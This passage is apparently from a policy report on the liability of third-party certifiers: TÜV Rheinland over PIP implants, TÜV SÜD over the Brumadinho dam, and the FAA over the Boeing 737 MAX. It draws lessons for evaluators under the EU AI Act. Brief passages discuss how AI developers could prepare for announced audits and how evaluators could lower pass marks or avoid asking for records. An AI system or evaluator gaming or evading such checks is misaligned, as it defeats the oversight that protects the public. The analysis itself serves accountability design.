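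French courts gradually reached the opposite conclusion. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation annulled a 2015 decision that had favoured TÜV and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris. In February 2021 the Aix court, ruling on a separate group of claims, held TÜV liable to 13,456 women. The Paris court also found against TÜV that May, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010. The appeal court in Versailles rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation annulled the Versailles decision and the Paris time limit, as the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The court upheld the finding in the Aix case that TÜV had been at fault, and sent the remaining questions to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings in 2024 that accepted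 a certifier's liability.

French law favoured the claimants. Under a general rule in the civil code, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, so the claimants did not first have to prove a separate duty of care. Distributors could also claim for financial losses, which the English and American judges in the auditing cases were much more reluctant to allow.

### Whether the purchase records should have exposed the fraud

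The claimants' case rests on comparing the gel that PIP bought with the implants it made. If an implant holds about 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need six tonnes, but in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) calls the mismatch obvious and says that TÜV should have responded with surprise visits. Since PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors, the court concluded that a surprise visit would necessarily have uncovered the fraud. TÜV could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

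TÜV replied that none of this was part of its normal work. Under professional standards, auditors were supposed to take samples, for example by following a few batches through production and checking that PIP had ordered, received and stored their materials correctly. Comparing total purchases with total production was much harder, it said, because PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel, calculate how much each product needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that this made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion.

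One difficulty with the French position is that *Schmitt* does not require a notified body to examine business records until it has a warning sign, and the French judges found the warning sign in those records. The judges could rely on the records because TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The auditors had also checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Because they had looked at the purchasing records, they were responsible for noticing an obvious anomaly in them.

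This is persuasive for the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. By then PIP had gone almost eleven months without buying the main ingredient of one of its products. An auditor could have found that out without reconciling the accounts, by asking for the most recent order. If PIP had claimed to be using old stock, the auditor could have asked to see it. TÜV's objection is stronger for years in which PIP bought some Nusil gel, because only a calculation would have shown that it was too little.

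Hindsight may have made the anomaly look more obvious than it was. The judges knew from a criminal investigation that the gel was the problem, whereas the auditors had to check many materials without knowing which one mattered. The claimants also relied on supposed warnings from outside PIP's records, such as a temporary French suspension of its silicone implants in December 2000 and an American refusal to approve them earlier that year. TÜV said nobody had told it about the American decision. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle that dispute, because it considered the purchase records sufficient.

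The French courts found that TÜV was careless. Nobody has shown that it knew about the gel, whereas prosecutors allege that the certifier of the Brumadinho dam in Brazil knew of the danger there. In the Aix case, the judges decided that the danger had been hidden from TÜV, but that this did not excuse its inadequate checks.

An AI evaluator could face a similar argument if it reviewed a developer's computing records and missed that they showed far more model training than the developer had disclosed. It would struggle to argue that it had checked only whether the developer kept proper records. An evaluator that never asked for the records would be legally safer, at least under *Schmitt*, so evaluators have a perverse incentive not to ask. A contract or law specifying which records the evaluator must examine would remove much of that incentive.

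### Which women could claim, and for what period

After finding TÜV at fault, the French courts still had to decide which injuries its mistakes had caused. The Aix court held TÜV responsible for implants that carried the CE mark from April 2001 to March 2010. The Cour de cassation annulled that part of the decision as contradictory, because PIP began using the unapproved gel in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004.

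If TÜV had caught the fraud at the 2004 audit, a woman who received her implants in 2003 would still have received them, but she might have had them removed years earlier. TÜV's mistake could therefore have added to her harm. The same applies to AI models that stay in use for a long time. An evaluator that misses a danger at its second review did not cause earlier incidents, but it may have prolonged the risk.

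Claimants also had to prove that they had received the model TÜV certified, and the Aix court turned away 6,205 women whose documents did not show this. Someone harmed by an AI system would probably find this even harder to prove, because one product name can cover many versions and users usually have no record of which one they used.

TÜV had used auditors from a French company in the same group that was not itself a notified body. The Cour de cassation upheld a finding of fault against that company too, because its staff had taken part in the audits and checked the purchasing department. An AI evaluator's subcontractors could also be liable, even if another organization signed the report.

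### What TÜV has had to pay

The courts first awarded the women provisional sums while experts assessed their injuries. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each woman in two further cases. The Aix court confirmed those payments in 2021 as an advance on damages for anxiety. They total about €40 million for the 13,456 women whose claims the court accepted. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) set provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000.

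Final awards are larger. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, or €16,555 on average, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2026 the Toulon court set individual damages for another 359 women after expert assessments. TÜV has to pay provisionally, but the judgment is not final.

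TÜV Rheinland's annual report, *Unternehmensbericht 2025* (2026), shows that at the end of 2025 the company had set aside €472.1 million for the French cases and expected to recover €378.8 million from insurers. The difference, €93.3 million, is a little under two-fifths of that year's operating profit of €242 million. The final cost could be higher or lower, because the courts have not decided how many claims are valid and TÜV has only begun to enforce some of its claims on the insurers. One insurer argued that its policy covered only part of the damage, but the Toulon court rejected this in January.

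PIP could not pay. A French appeal court capped the cover from its insurer, Allianz, at €3 million, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, which would be about €100 for each of the 30,000 patients in France. According to Euronews (2021), one of TÜV's lawyers suggested that the claimants had made the company a scapegoat because it was solvent. TÜV's solvency may explain why they pursued it so persistently, but it doesn't affect whether the auditors should have noticed the missing gel.

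TÜV can absorb a loss on this scale because it has about 28,550 employees and annual revenue of almost €3 billion. People who won a case against a small, uninsured AI evaluator might recover little more than they could from PIP.

### Surprise visits and insurance under the new device rules

The EU replaced the 1993 directive with the Medical Device Regulation, which it adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. The PIP scandal helped lead to the tougher rules, according to the Jersey Evening Post. Notified bodies must now audit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. A fraud that lasted as long as PIP's would therefore overlap with at least one unannounced audit.

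For class III devices, the regulation also requires notified bodies to check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer made or bought matches the number of finished devices. TÜV had called essentially this check too complicated to do routinely. TÜV could argue that the EU added the duty because it did not already exist. The claimants could reply that the new rule proves such a check was feasible.

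The 1993 directive already required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumed their liability. The 2017 regulation adds that the cover must reflect the amount and geographic spread of a notified body's work and the risks of the devices it certifies, but it sets no minimum sum. Judging by the PIP provisions, a body certifying products used by tens of thousands of people might need hundreds of millions of euros in cover.

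### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses notified bodies, but for most of the high-risk uses it lists, developers can assess their own systems.

| Kind of AI | Does it need a notified body? | Start of the duty after the 2026 delay |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition that identifies people at a distance | Yes, unless the developer fully applies EU-recognized standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
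| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | No, the developer assesses itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | Yes, if the law on that product requires outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | No | None |

If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisor replaces the notified body. The duties in the first two rows were due to start in August 2026, and those in the third in August 2027. The EU postponed them during 2026, so as of December 2026 the AI Act does not yet require any developer to obtain a notified body's certificate.

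The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. A body must be independent of the developers it assesses and competent to judge their systems. It must also carry appropriate liability insurance unless, as under device law, the state assumes its liability. The TÜV annual report that sets out its PIP provisions also lists the testing and certification of AI systems as a business opportunity.

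A notified body for AI will have some powers that would have helped at PIP. It examines the developer's quality system and technical documentation, and can get access to the system's training and testing data. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. It can also inspect the trained model if other methods are not enough. After certification, it audits the developer periodically and may retest the system during these audits. But the act does not require surprise visits, so a developer could prepare for an audit as PIP did. A notified body could partly make up for this by anonymously sending test questions to the public version of a system and comparing the answers with those of the certified version.

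The AI Act does not settle whether a person harmed by a certified system can sue the notified body. Courts would probably follow *Schmitt* and leave the matter to national law, so a French claimant might again win where a German one would lose. The certification and insurance duties do not cover evaluators of general-purpose models. Under the act, an organization can test a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol for its developer without being a notified body or having insurance.

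## The Brumadinho dam and the engineers who signed it off

Brazilian prosecutors accuse TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, of declaring a mining dam stable when its engineers knew it was unsafe. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. The victims' families count 272, including two unborn children. No court has yet decided whether the accusation is true.

### What TÜV SÜD declared

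The dam held back tailings, the wet waste from processing ore, at an iron mine near Brumadinho in the state of Minas Gerais. It belonged to the mining company Vale, whose offices and canteen stood directly below it. About 250 of the dead were Vale employees, according to *Brazil superior court rejects Brumadinho indictments on procedural grounds*.

TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary issued a stability declaration for the dam in September 2018. The declaration served as a full clearance. According to a *Q&A* from the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), Brazilian mine owners are responsible for the safety of their own dams, and the authorities usually step in only if an assessor reports a problem. ECCHR is a campaign group that helped victims' relatives file a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD, so it is not a neutral source.

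According to Insurance Journal (2019), TÜV SÜD wrote in the report behind the declaration that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability, but it also included pictures of cracks in the drainage channels and recommended a new monitoring system that could detect tiny movements in the soil. Someone who knew only that TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable would not have known about the cracks or the recommendation.

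### The factor of safety

Engineers summarize a dam's stability in one number:

factor of safety = strength resisting a slide ÷ load driving it

At a safety factor of 1, a dam is on the point of failing. Engineers want a higher value because the strength and the load are both estimates. For wet tailings, they also run an undrained analysis, which assumes the water cannot escape quickly, so its pressure weakens the material. This helps them judge the risk of liquefaction, in which the tailings lose their strength and behave more like a liquid. An expert committee later concluded that liquefaction destroyed the Brumadinho dam, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*.

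The undrained analysis at Brumadinho gave a safety factor of 1.09, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). Engineers normally look for about 1.3, which means the material can lose 23% of its strength before the dam fails. At 1.09, it can lose only 8%.

An 8% overestimate of the strength would have been easy to make. According to the summary, the readings of water pressure inside the dam were unreliable, and the data from the inclinometers, which measure sideways movement in the ground, were "completely worthless", partly because the instruments had been installed incorrectly. Nobody had properly studied the foundation, so the engineers had no information about what might trigger liquefaction.

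A competent engineer could have honestly calculated a safety factor of 1.09, but it is harder to explain why TÜV SÜD called a dam with that factor stable. According to ECCHR's *Factsheet* (2026), criminal investigators found that the subsidiary had lowered its standard so that the dam would pass. An AI evaluator that had not published a pass mark could do the same after a disappointing test, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

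### What the engineers knew

The strongest evidence against TÜV SÜD comes from its own staff. Hill (2019), in *Brazil dam*, reported for the BBC that documents and e-mails seized by investigators show employees knew for about a year that there was liquefaction at the dam. E-mails from the following months show that the firm's analyses fell short of the official level for certification. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had reported drainage problems in March 2018, and its recommendations were largely ignored. It says the engineers then used a new and faulty calculation method instead of refusing to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations.

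Commercial pressure may have influenced the decision to sign off the dam. ECCHR says internal e-mails suggest TÜV SÜD employees feared losing Vale as a client if they refused. The official experts who examined the collapse noted that Vale had hired TÜV SÜD as both a consultant and an external auditor, according to Brasil de Fato. Andersen had a similar conflict of interest at Enron.

A Vale document of 3 October 2018 rated the dam twice as likely to fail as the company's guidelines allowed, according to Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale Knew Its Tailings Dam Had Higher Risk of Collapse* (2019). An outside auditor had recommended studying the risk of liquefaction as early as 2003. These warnings make it harder for Vale to say that the declaration misled it, but they do not help TÜV SÜD much, because the declaration also mattered to the authorities and to the people below the dam.

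Some evidence favours the engineers. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History* draws on a later expert panel's report to argue that the dam was only marginally stable for most of its working life, and that neither its owners nor their consulting engineers clearly recognized this. The engineers may therefore have known that the calculated factor of safety was low without believing that a collapse was likely. Auditors had been reporting a low factor since 2003 and the dam was still standing, so 1.09 might have seemed less alarming in 2018 than it does now.

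### Replacing an assessor to get a favourable opinion

ECCHR says several other firms had refused to certify the dam because of safety defects before TÜV SÜD agreed to. Prosecutors allege that this was part of a pattern in which Vale took contracts away from certifiers whose results went against its interests.

A client can get a wrong opinion this way even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe dam, and that their mistakes are independent. A client with an unsafe dam that asks one assessor has a 20% chance of getting a favourable opinion. If it asks up to four assessors, stopping when one agrees, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The public sees the favourable opinion but not the refusals.

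American rules on company audits partly deal with this problem. A listed company that changes its auditor must disclose recent disagreements with the old one and ask it to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would require developers to disclose which evaluators had declined to give an opinion or had lost access before finishing. This would help the next evaluator as well as the public. An evaluator that knew three others had refused would have good reason to look harder, and would find it hard to justify not doing so.

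### TÜV SÜD's defence

TÜV SÜD says that the declaration described the condition of the dam when the firm sent it to Vale, and that a very comprehensive report came with it. The first point would matter if something, possibly drilling, changed that condition during the next four months. The official experts noted that international guides recommend drilling dry in dams like this one, because fluids have caused fractures elsewhere. If drilling after September 2018 set off the collapse, TÜV SÜD could argue that the cause arose after its assessment. The prosecution could answer that the dam's safety margin was already too small.

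The second point is a reasonable defence against Vale, which had the report and its warnings. It is much weaker against the families of people who worked or lived below the dam. Those people had no part in the exchange between the two companies, and their protection was the possibility that TÜV SÜD would refuse to sign off the dam.

The firm also says it has repeatedly offered to cooperate with the authorities and that its Brazilian employees gave prosecutors detailed information. In 2019, however, a prosecutor and a lawmaker complained to the BBC that the firm was not cooperating.

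### Where the cases stand

More than seven years after the collapse, no criminal or civil court has ruled on TÜV SÜD's responsibility.

| Case | Defendants | Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, Brazil | Vale, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary and 16 people, five of them from TÜV SÜD | Homicide and environmental crimes | Hearings began on 23 February 2026 and may run until May 2027 |
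| Criminal, Germany | None yet; prosecutors are investigating TÜV SÜD and one employee | Shared responsibility for the deaths and environmental damage | No announced decision on charges |
| Civil, Germany | TÜV SÜD | About €600 million for more than 1,500 claimants | The court is moving on to technical evidence and witnesses |
| Employment claim, Germany | TÜV SÜD | Compensation for about 200 people, with support from trade unions | First hearings took place in September 2022 |

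State prosecutors in Brazil brought charges in early 2020, but the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) threw them out because they belonged in a federal court, and the case had to start again in 2023. When the hearings opened, there were 17 defendants, according to TRF6 (2026), the federal court responsible. The STJ then restored the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, in April, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026).

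*Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reported in June that three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale had asked the STJ to end the prosecution. The court refused, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). That decision let the trial continue but did not find anyone guilty.

The main charge against the individuals is homicide with conditional intent. Prosecutors must show that an engineer foresaw that people might die and accepted that risk, but not that the engineer wanted anyone to die. Negligence is not enough, so the trial may depend on whether the engineers saw the dam's safety factor of 1.09 as a sign of real danger or only as a poor result.

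Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) upheld a fine of 86 million reais (about €14 million) against Vale for withholding information about the dam's stability, according to Brasil de Fato. The ruling does not establish what TÜV SÜD's engineers knew.

A final verdict on Brumadinho could be years away. *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (Fonseca, 2026) reported in September 2026 that an appeal court had convicted the mining company Samarco and three former managers over the 2015 collapse, which killed 19 people. Samarco's owners, Vale and BHP, remained acquitted.

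In Germany, Munich prosecutors said in May that they expected to finish investigating by the end of 2026 or early 2027. ECCHR warns that a ten-year time limit for prosecution is approaching. The larger civil case is also in Munich, but the court is applying Brazilian law because the harm happened in Brazil. Pogust Goodhead, the law firm representing the claimants, says in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that close relatives of the dead are each seeking around €680,000. The claimants argue that a refusal to certify the dam would have led to evacuations, public warnings and limits on the mine's operations. Nascimento (2026), in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, reported on 1 December that the engineers who had certified the dam were to give evidence in Munich.

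### What a personal signature adds

Police jailed the two engineers who had vouched for the dam, along with three Vale employees, four days after the collapse. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) later ordered their release, as ((o))eco's *STJ manda soltar engenheiros que atestaram segurança de Brumadinho* reported, but the engineers had already faced a consequence that a firm cannot.

The risk of prison gives engineers a reason to refuse a bad certificate even when their employer wants to keep the client, because they cannot insure against it as a firm can insure against damages, which TÜV Rheinland did. A personal signature makes the threat more credible because it identifies someone who accepted the conclusion. Without one, a firm can attribute a decision to a whole team, and investigators may struggle to find anyone who made it.

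If the allegations are true, this threat did not stop the engineers at Brumadinho from signing the declaration. One likely reason is that prosecution seemed remote. ECCHR says such cases in Minas Gerais usually end without a result, whereas Vale could have taken its business elsewhere immediately. A professional body can act faster than a criminal court. According to ECCHR, the accused Brazilians have already lost their registration as engineers, although no court has convicted them.

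A signature can also put too much blame on the person who signs. A junior engineer may sign because a manager insists, and punishing only the engineer would leave the manager free to pressure the next one. The Brazilian prosecutors have tried to avoid this by charging people at several levels of both companies, including a TÜV SÜD employee from Germany.

### Whether criminal liability drives careful engineers away

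Even good engineers sometimes approve a dam that later fails. Suppose an engineer signs for 20 dams a year over 25 years, and each dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in the year after a competent inspection. The engineer then has about a 5% chance of signing for at least one dam that collapses within the year. If police arrest whoever signed before anyone has checked the work, a careful engineer may leave the field, and the client will hire someone who worries less. Losing careful people would be especially serious in AI evaluation, which already has few specialists.

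The evidence that this has happened is thin. Claims Journal reported in 2021 that TÜV SÜD no longer offered dam safety inspections, but a firm facing criminal charges may leave a business for many reasons. The assessors that refused to certify the dam are better evidence of how the law treats caution. All 16 individual defendants come from Vale or TÜV SÜD, so those who refused have not had to defend themselves in this trial, though they may have lost Vale's business by refusing.

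Frightened engineers might also stay in the profession and write reports that commit them to nothing. At Brumadinho, a report saying that the data were too poor to support an opinion would have been accurate, and it might have saved lives, because Vale needed a positive declaration. A vague report can do more harm in AI evaluation, because a developer can usually release its model whatever the evaluator writes, and the report may look like approval.

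Lawmakers could reduce both risks by reserving criminal penalties for people who knowingly make false statements or accept a danger they have recognized. Professional bodies and claims for damages, covered by insurance, could deal with honest mistakes. Lawmakers could also require reports to state the calculated result, the pass mark chosen beforehand and any doubts about the data, which would make it harder to write an uninformative report.

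If a law required a named person to sign an AI audit, the signature could cover facts that person knows, such as which version the team tested, which tests it ran and which findings it removed from the draft. A careful auditor could sign such a statement without guaranteeing that the model would never cause harm.

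## The Boeing 737 MAX and a system that changed during certification

TÜV SÜD argues that it described the Brumadinho dam only as it was in September 2018. The Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, changed while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still certifying it. Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA engineers did not fully understand the new version. The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

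### How the FAA delegates its work to Boeing

American law lets the FAA authorize qualified private people to do the examination, testing and inspection required for a certificate. A unit of Boeing employees checks the company's designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. These employees must put the interests of the FAA and the flying public ahead of Boeing's, although Boeing pays their salaries. A European notified body is at least a separate company from the manufacturer whose products it assesses.

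Most aviation authorities delegate some work because it gives them access to more experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the authority supervises it properly. But Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom only 24 were engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. Boeing's procedures required them to try to solve problems inside the company before involving the FAA's experts.

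The FAA at first delegated to Boeing about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report and judge Boeing and the FAA more harshly than the international panel does, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to work from.

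### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient 737 quickly, to compete with Airbus. The new engines were too big for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken, although FAA rules required smooth resistance. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

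The first version activated only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were unusually high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that could activate at low speed without a high G-force and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

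MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

| Date | What Boeing did | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
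| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing; Boeing does not tell it |
| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, Speed Trim | |
| April 2015 | | Keeps the right to approve the stabilizer safety analysis |
| December 2015 | An engineer with delegated FAA authority asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | |
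| 30 March 2016 | Leaders approve the redesign; hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Agrees to the removal; the official does not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test pilot reports repeated activations, a review meeting decides not to redesign MCAS | |
| November–December 2016 | Submits the stabilizer safety analysis | Accepts it and delegates its approval to Boeing |
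| January 2017 | Submits the flight-control computer safety analysis | Rejects it for corrections, and delegates approval of the final version to Boeing |

### The safety analysis and the missing updates

Boeing relied on pilots to correct a malfunction. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes one second to recognize a problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so four seconds gave

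0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, the movement would have stopped after about two seconds. Under the new limit it could continue for about nine, so a slow reaction allowed a much larger movement, and MCAS could then activate again.

The 2012 simulator result shows that a slow reaction was already dangerous in the first design. Boeing recorded the result in internal documents but was not required to send it to the FAA. The international panel found no studies to support the four-second assumption. It cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected something to go wrong.

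Boeing's safety analysis also depended on a questionable probability. It classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that the probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular range of conditions. The system itself could therefore fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000:

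1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The panel said this was not a standard approach and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. If a faulty sensor can set off MCAS during an ordinary climb, the failure does not require unusual conditions and is 1,000 times as likely as the calculation suggests.

Boeing recorded the higher limit of 2.5 degrees in an internal engineering document on the day its leaders approved the redesign, but it did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the use of MCAS at low speed. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment that omitted important assumptions and came too late to influence the design. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of documents from the previous 737.

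### What the FAA knew

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly identified the system to the FAA by name and called it new. It also said that it had told regulators many times about the low-speed expansion, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests.

The evidence partly supports Boeing. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reported that FAA pilots who flew the aircraft in the summer of 2016 knew about the change, but few others at the agency did. According to Insurance Journal, the FAA's certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash, and some had never before seen a full account of how it worked.

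The minutes of the June 2013 meeting are more damaging to Boeing. They record a warning that stressing the novelty of MCAS might lead to "greater certification and training impact", and the Boeing employee who represented the FAA accepted the plan to call it an addition to Speed Trim. That description was technically correct. But the international panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS, and that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

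Boeing's delegated engineer had asked the right question about the sensor in 2015. In a similar exchange in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. The delegated engineer's concerns never reached the FAA.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realized what to do, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS activated more than 20 times on a flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

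Indonesia's final accident report, which the House committee quotes, found that relying on one sensor had left the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure. It added that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim. In November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement, but the order did not mention MCAS.

On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines flight took off from Addis Ababa. According to Ethiopia's interim report, MCAS activated four times. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

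Pilots may have contributed to the crashes, along with Boeing and the FAA. The Lion Air captain left out information that could have helped the next crew, and American investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about its pilots' performance. But neither point excuses the certification, which assumed that ordinary crews would cope with an MCAS failure.

### Who paid

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States in return for more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion for Boeing's airline customers, $500 million for the victims' families, and a $243.6 million fine. In 2022 Boeing also paid $200 million to settle a claim by the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had misled investors.

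The criminal case continued for almost five more years. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and prosecutors later said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing promised about $1.1 billion in fines, safety improvements and further compensation, including $444.5 million for the families. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, although he doubted that the agreement would hold Boeing properly to account.

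Boeing also accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in the civil courts and settled most of the families' claims. In November 2025, the jury in the first compensation trial awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a passenger.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. He had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and prosecutors charged him with fraud. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. The House committee had been unable to establish whether he knew about the redesign when he sent his request. Boeing's leaders had approved the change, its engineers had assessed it and Forkner had dealt with the FAA's training staff, so it was hard to prove that any one person knew all the relevant facts and intended to deceive.

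No court has ordered the FAA to compensate the families. Prosecutors treated the agency as a victim of Boeing's deception, as French judges treated TÜV Rheinland in the criminal case over PIP. French civil courts still ordered TÜV to pay because its checks had been careless, but the FAA has a defence that TÜV did not.

### Why the FAA is hard to sue

People can sue the US government for negligence only because Congress allowed such claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act's discretionary function exception bars damages claims over policy judgments that the law leaves to officials, even if the officials abused their discretion.

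The leading case on aircraft certification is *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In 1973 a fire started in a lavatory of a Varig Boeing 707 near Paris, and more than 120 people died. The airline and the victims' families argued that the FAA's predecessor had carelessly certified the aircraft with a waste bin that could not contain a fire. The Supreme Court heard the case together with a claim over a cabin heater fire in a small air taxi, and unanimously rejected both.

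The court reasoned that the manufacturer had a duty to make sure its aircraft met the rules, while the agency enforced this duty with spot checks. Deciding how much to check was a policy judgment, because the agency had to weigh safety against its limited staff and money. The inspectors also used their own judgment in choosing what to examine. Nothing in the record showed that an inspector had ever looked at the waste bin or the heater, which helped the government because the decision not to look was part of the policy.

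The same reasoning would protect most of what the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Using Boeing's staff and handing the MCAS safety analyses back to Boeing were choices about how to supervise. The exception does not cover an official who breaks a specific mandatory rule, but such a breach would be hard to find here. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA's own draft review after the first crash also found no failure to comply.

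The exception stops courts from using damages claims to reset an agency's priorities, which Congress and the government normally decide. But an agency may also face less risk of liability if it checks less closely. The exception would probably protect US government AI testers who chose to test a model for hacking ability but not for fraud. Private AI evaluators don't have this defence unless lawmakers give it to them.

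### The reforms of 2020

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event. This time the agency also had a board of independent experts examine the redesign, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

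In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including changes to systems like MCAS, and penalizes them for hiding it. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees. The FAA must also review certain critical design features before it delegates their certification.

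Two months later the inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure these employees were independent enough, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). In February 2024 an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities for retaliation against them. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. Among other things, it said that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

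The January 2024 panel blowout is weaker evidence against the reforms, because it resulted from missing bolts, not a hidden design change. The FAA now approves new versions more slowly, and by the end of 2025 it had not certified the MAX 7 or MAX 10. That suggests closer scrutiny, though technical problems caused some of the delay. It is still uncertain whether the FAA would now catch another change like the one to MCAS.

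### When a change needs a new assessment

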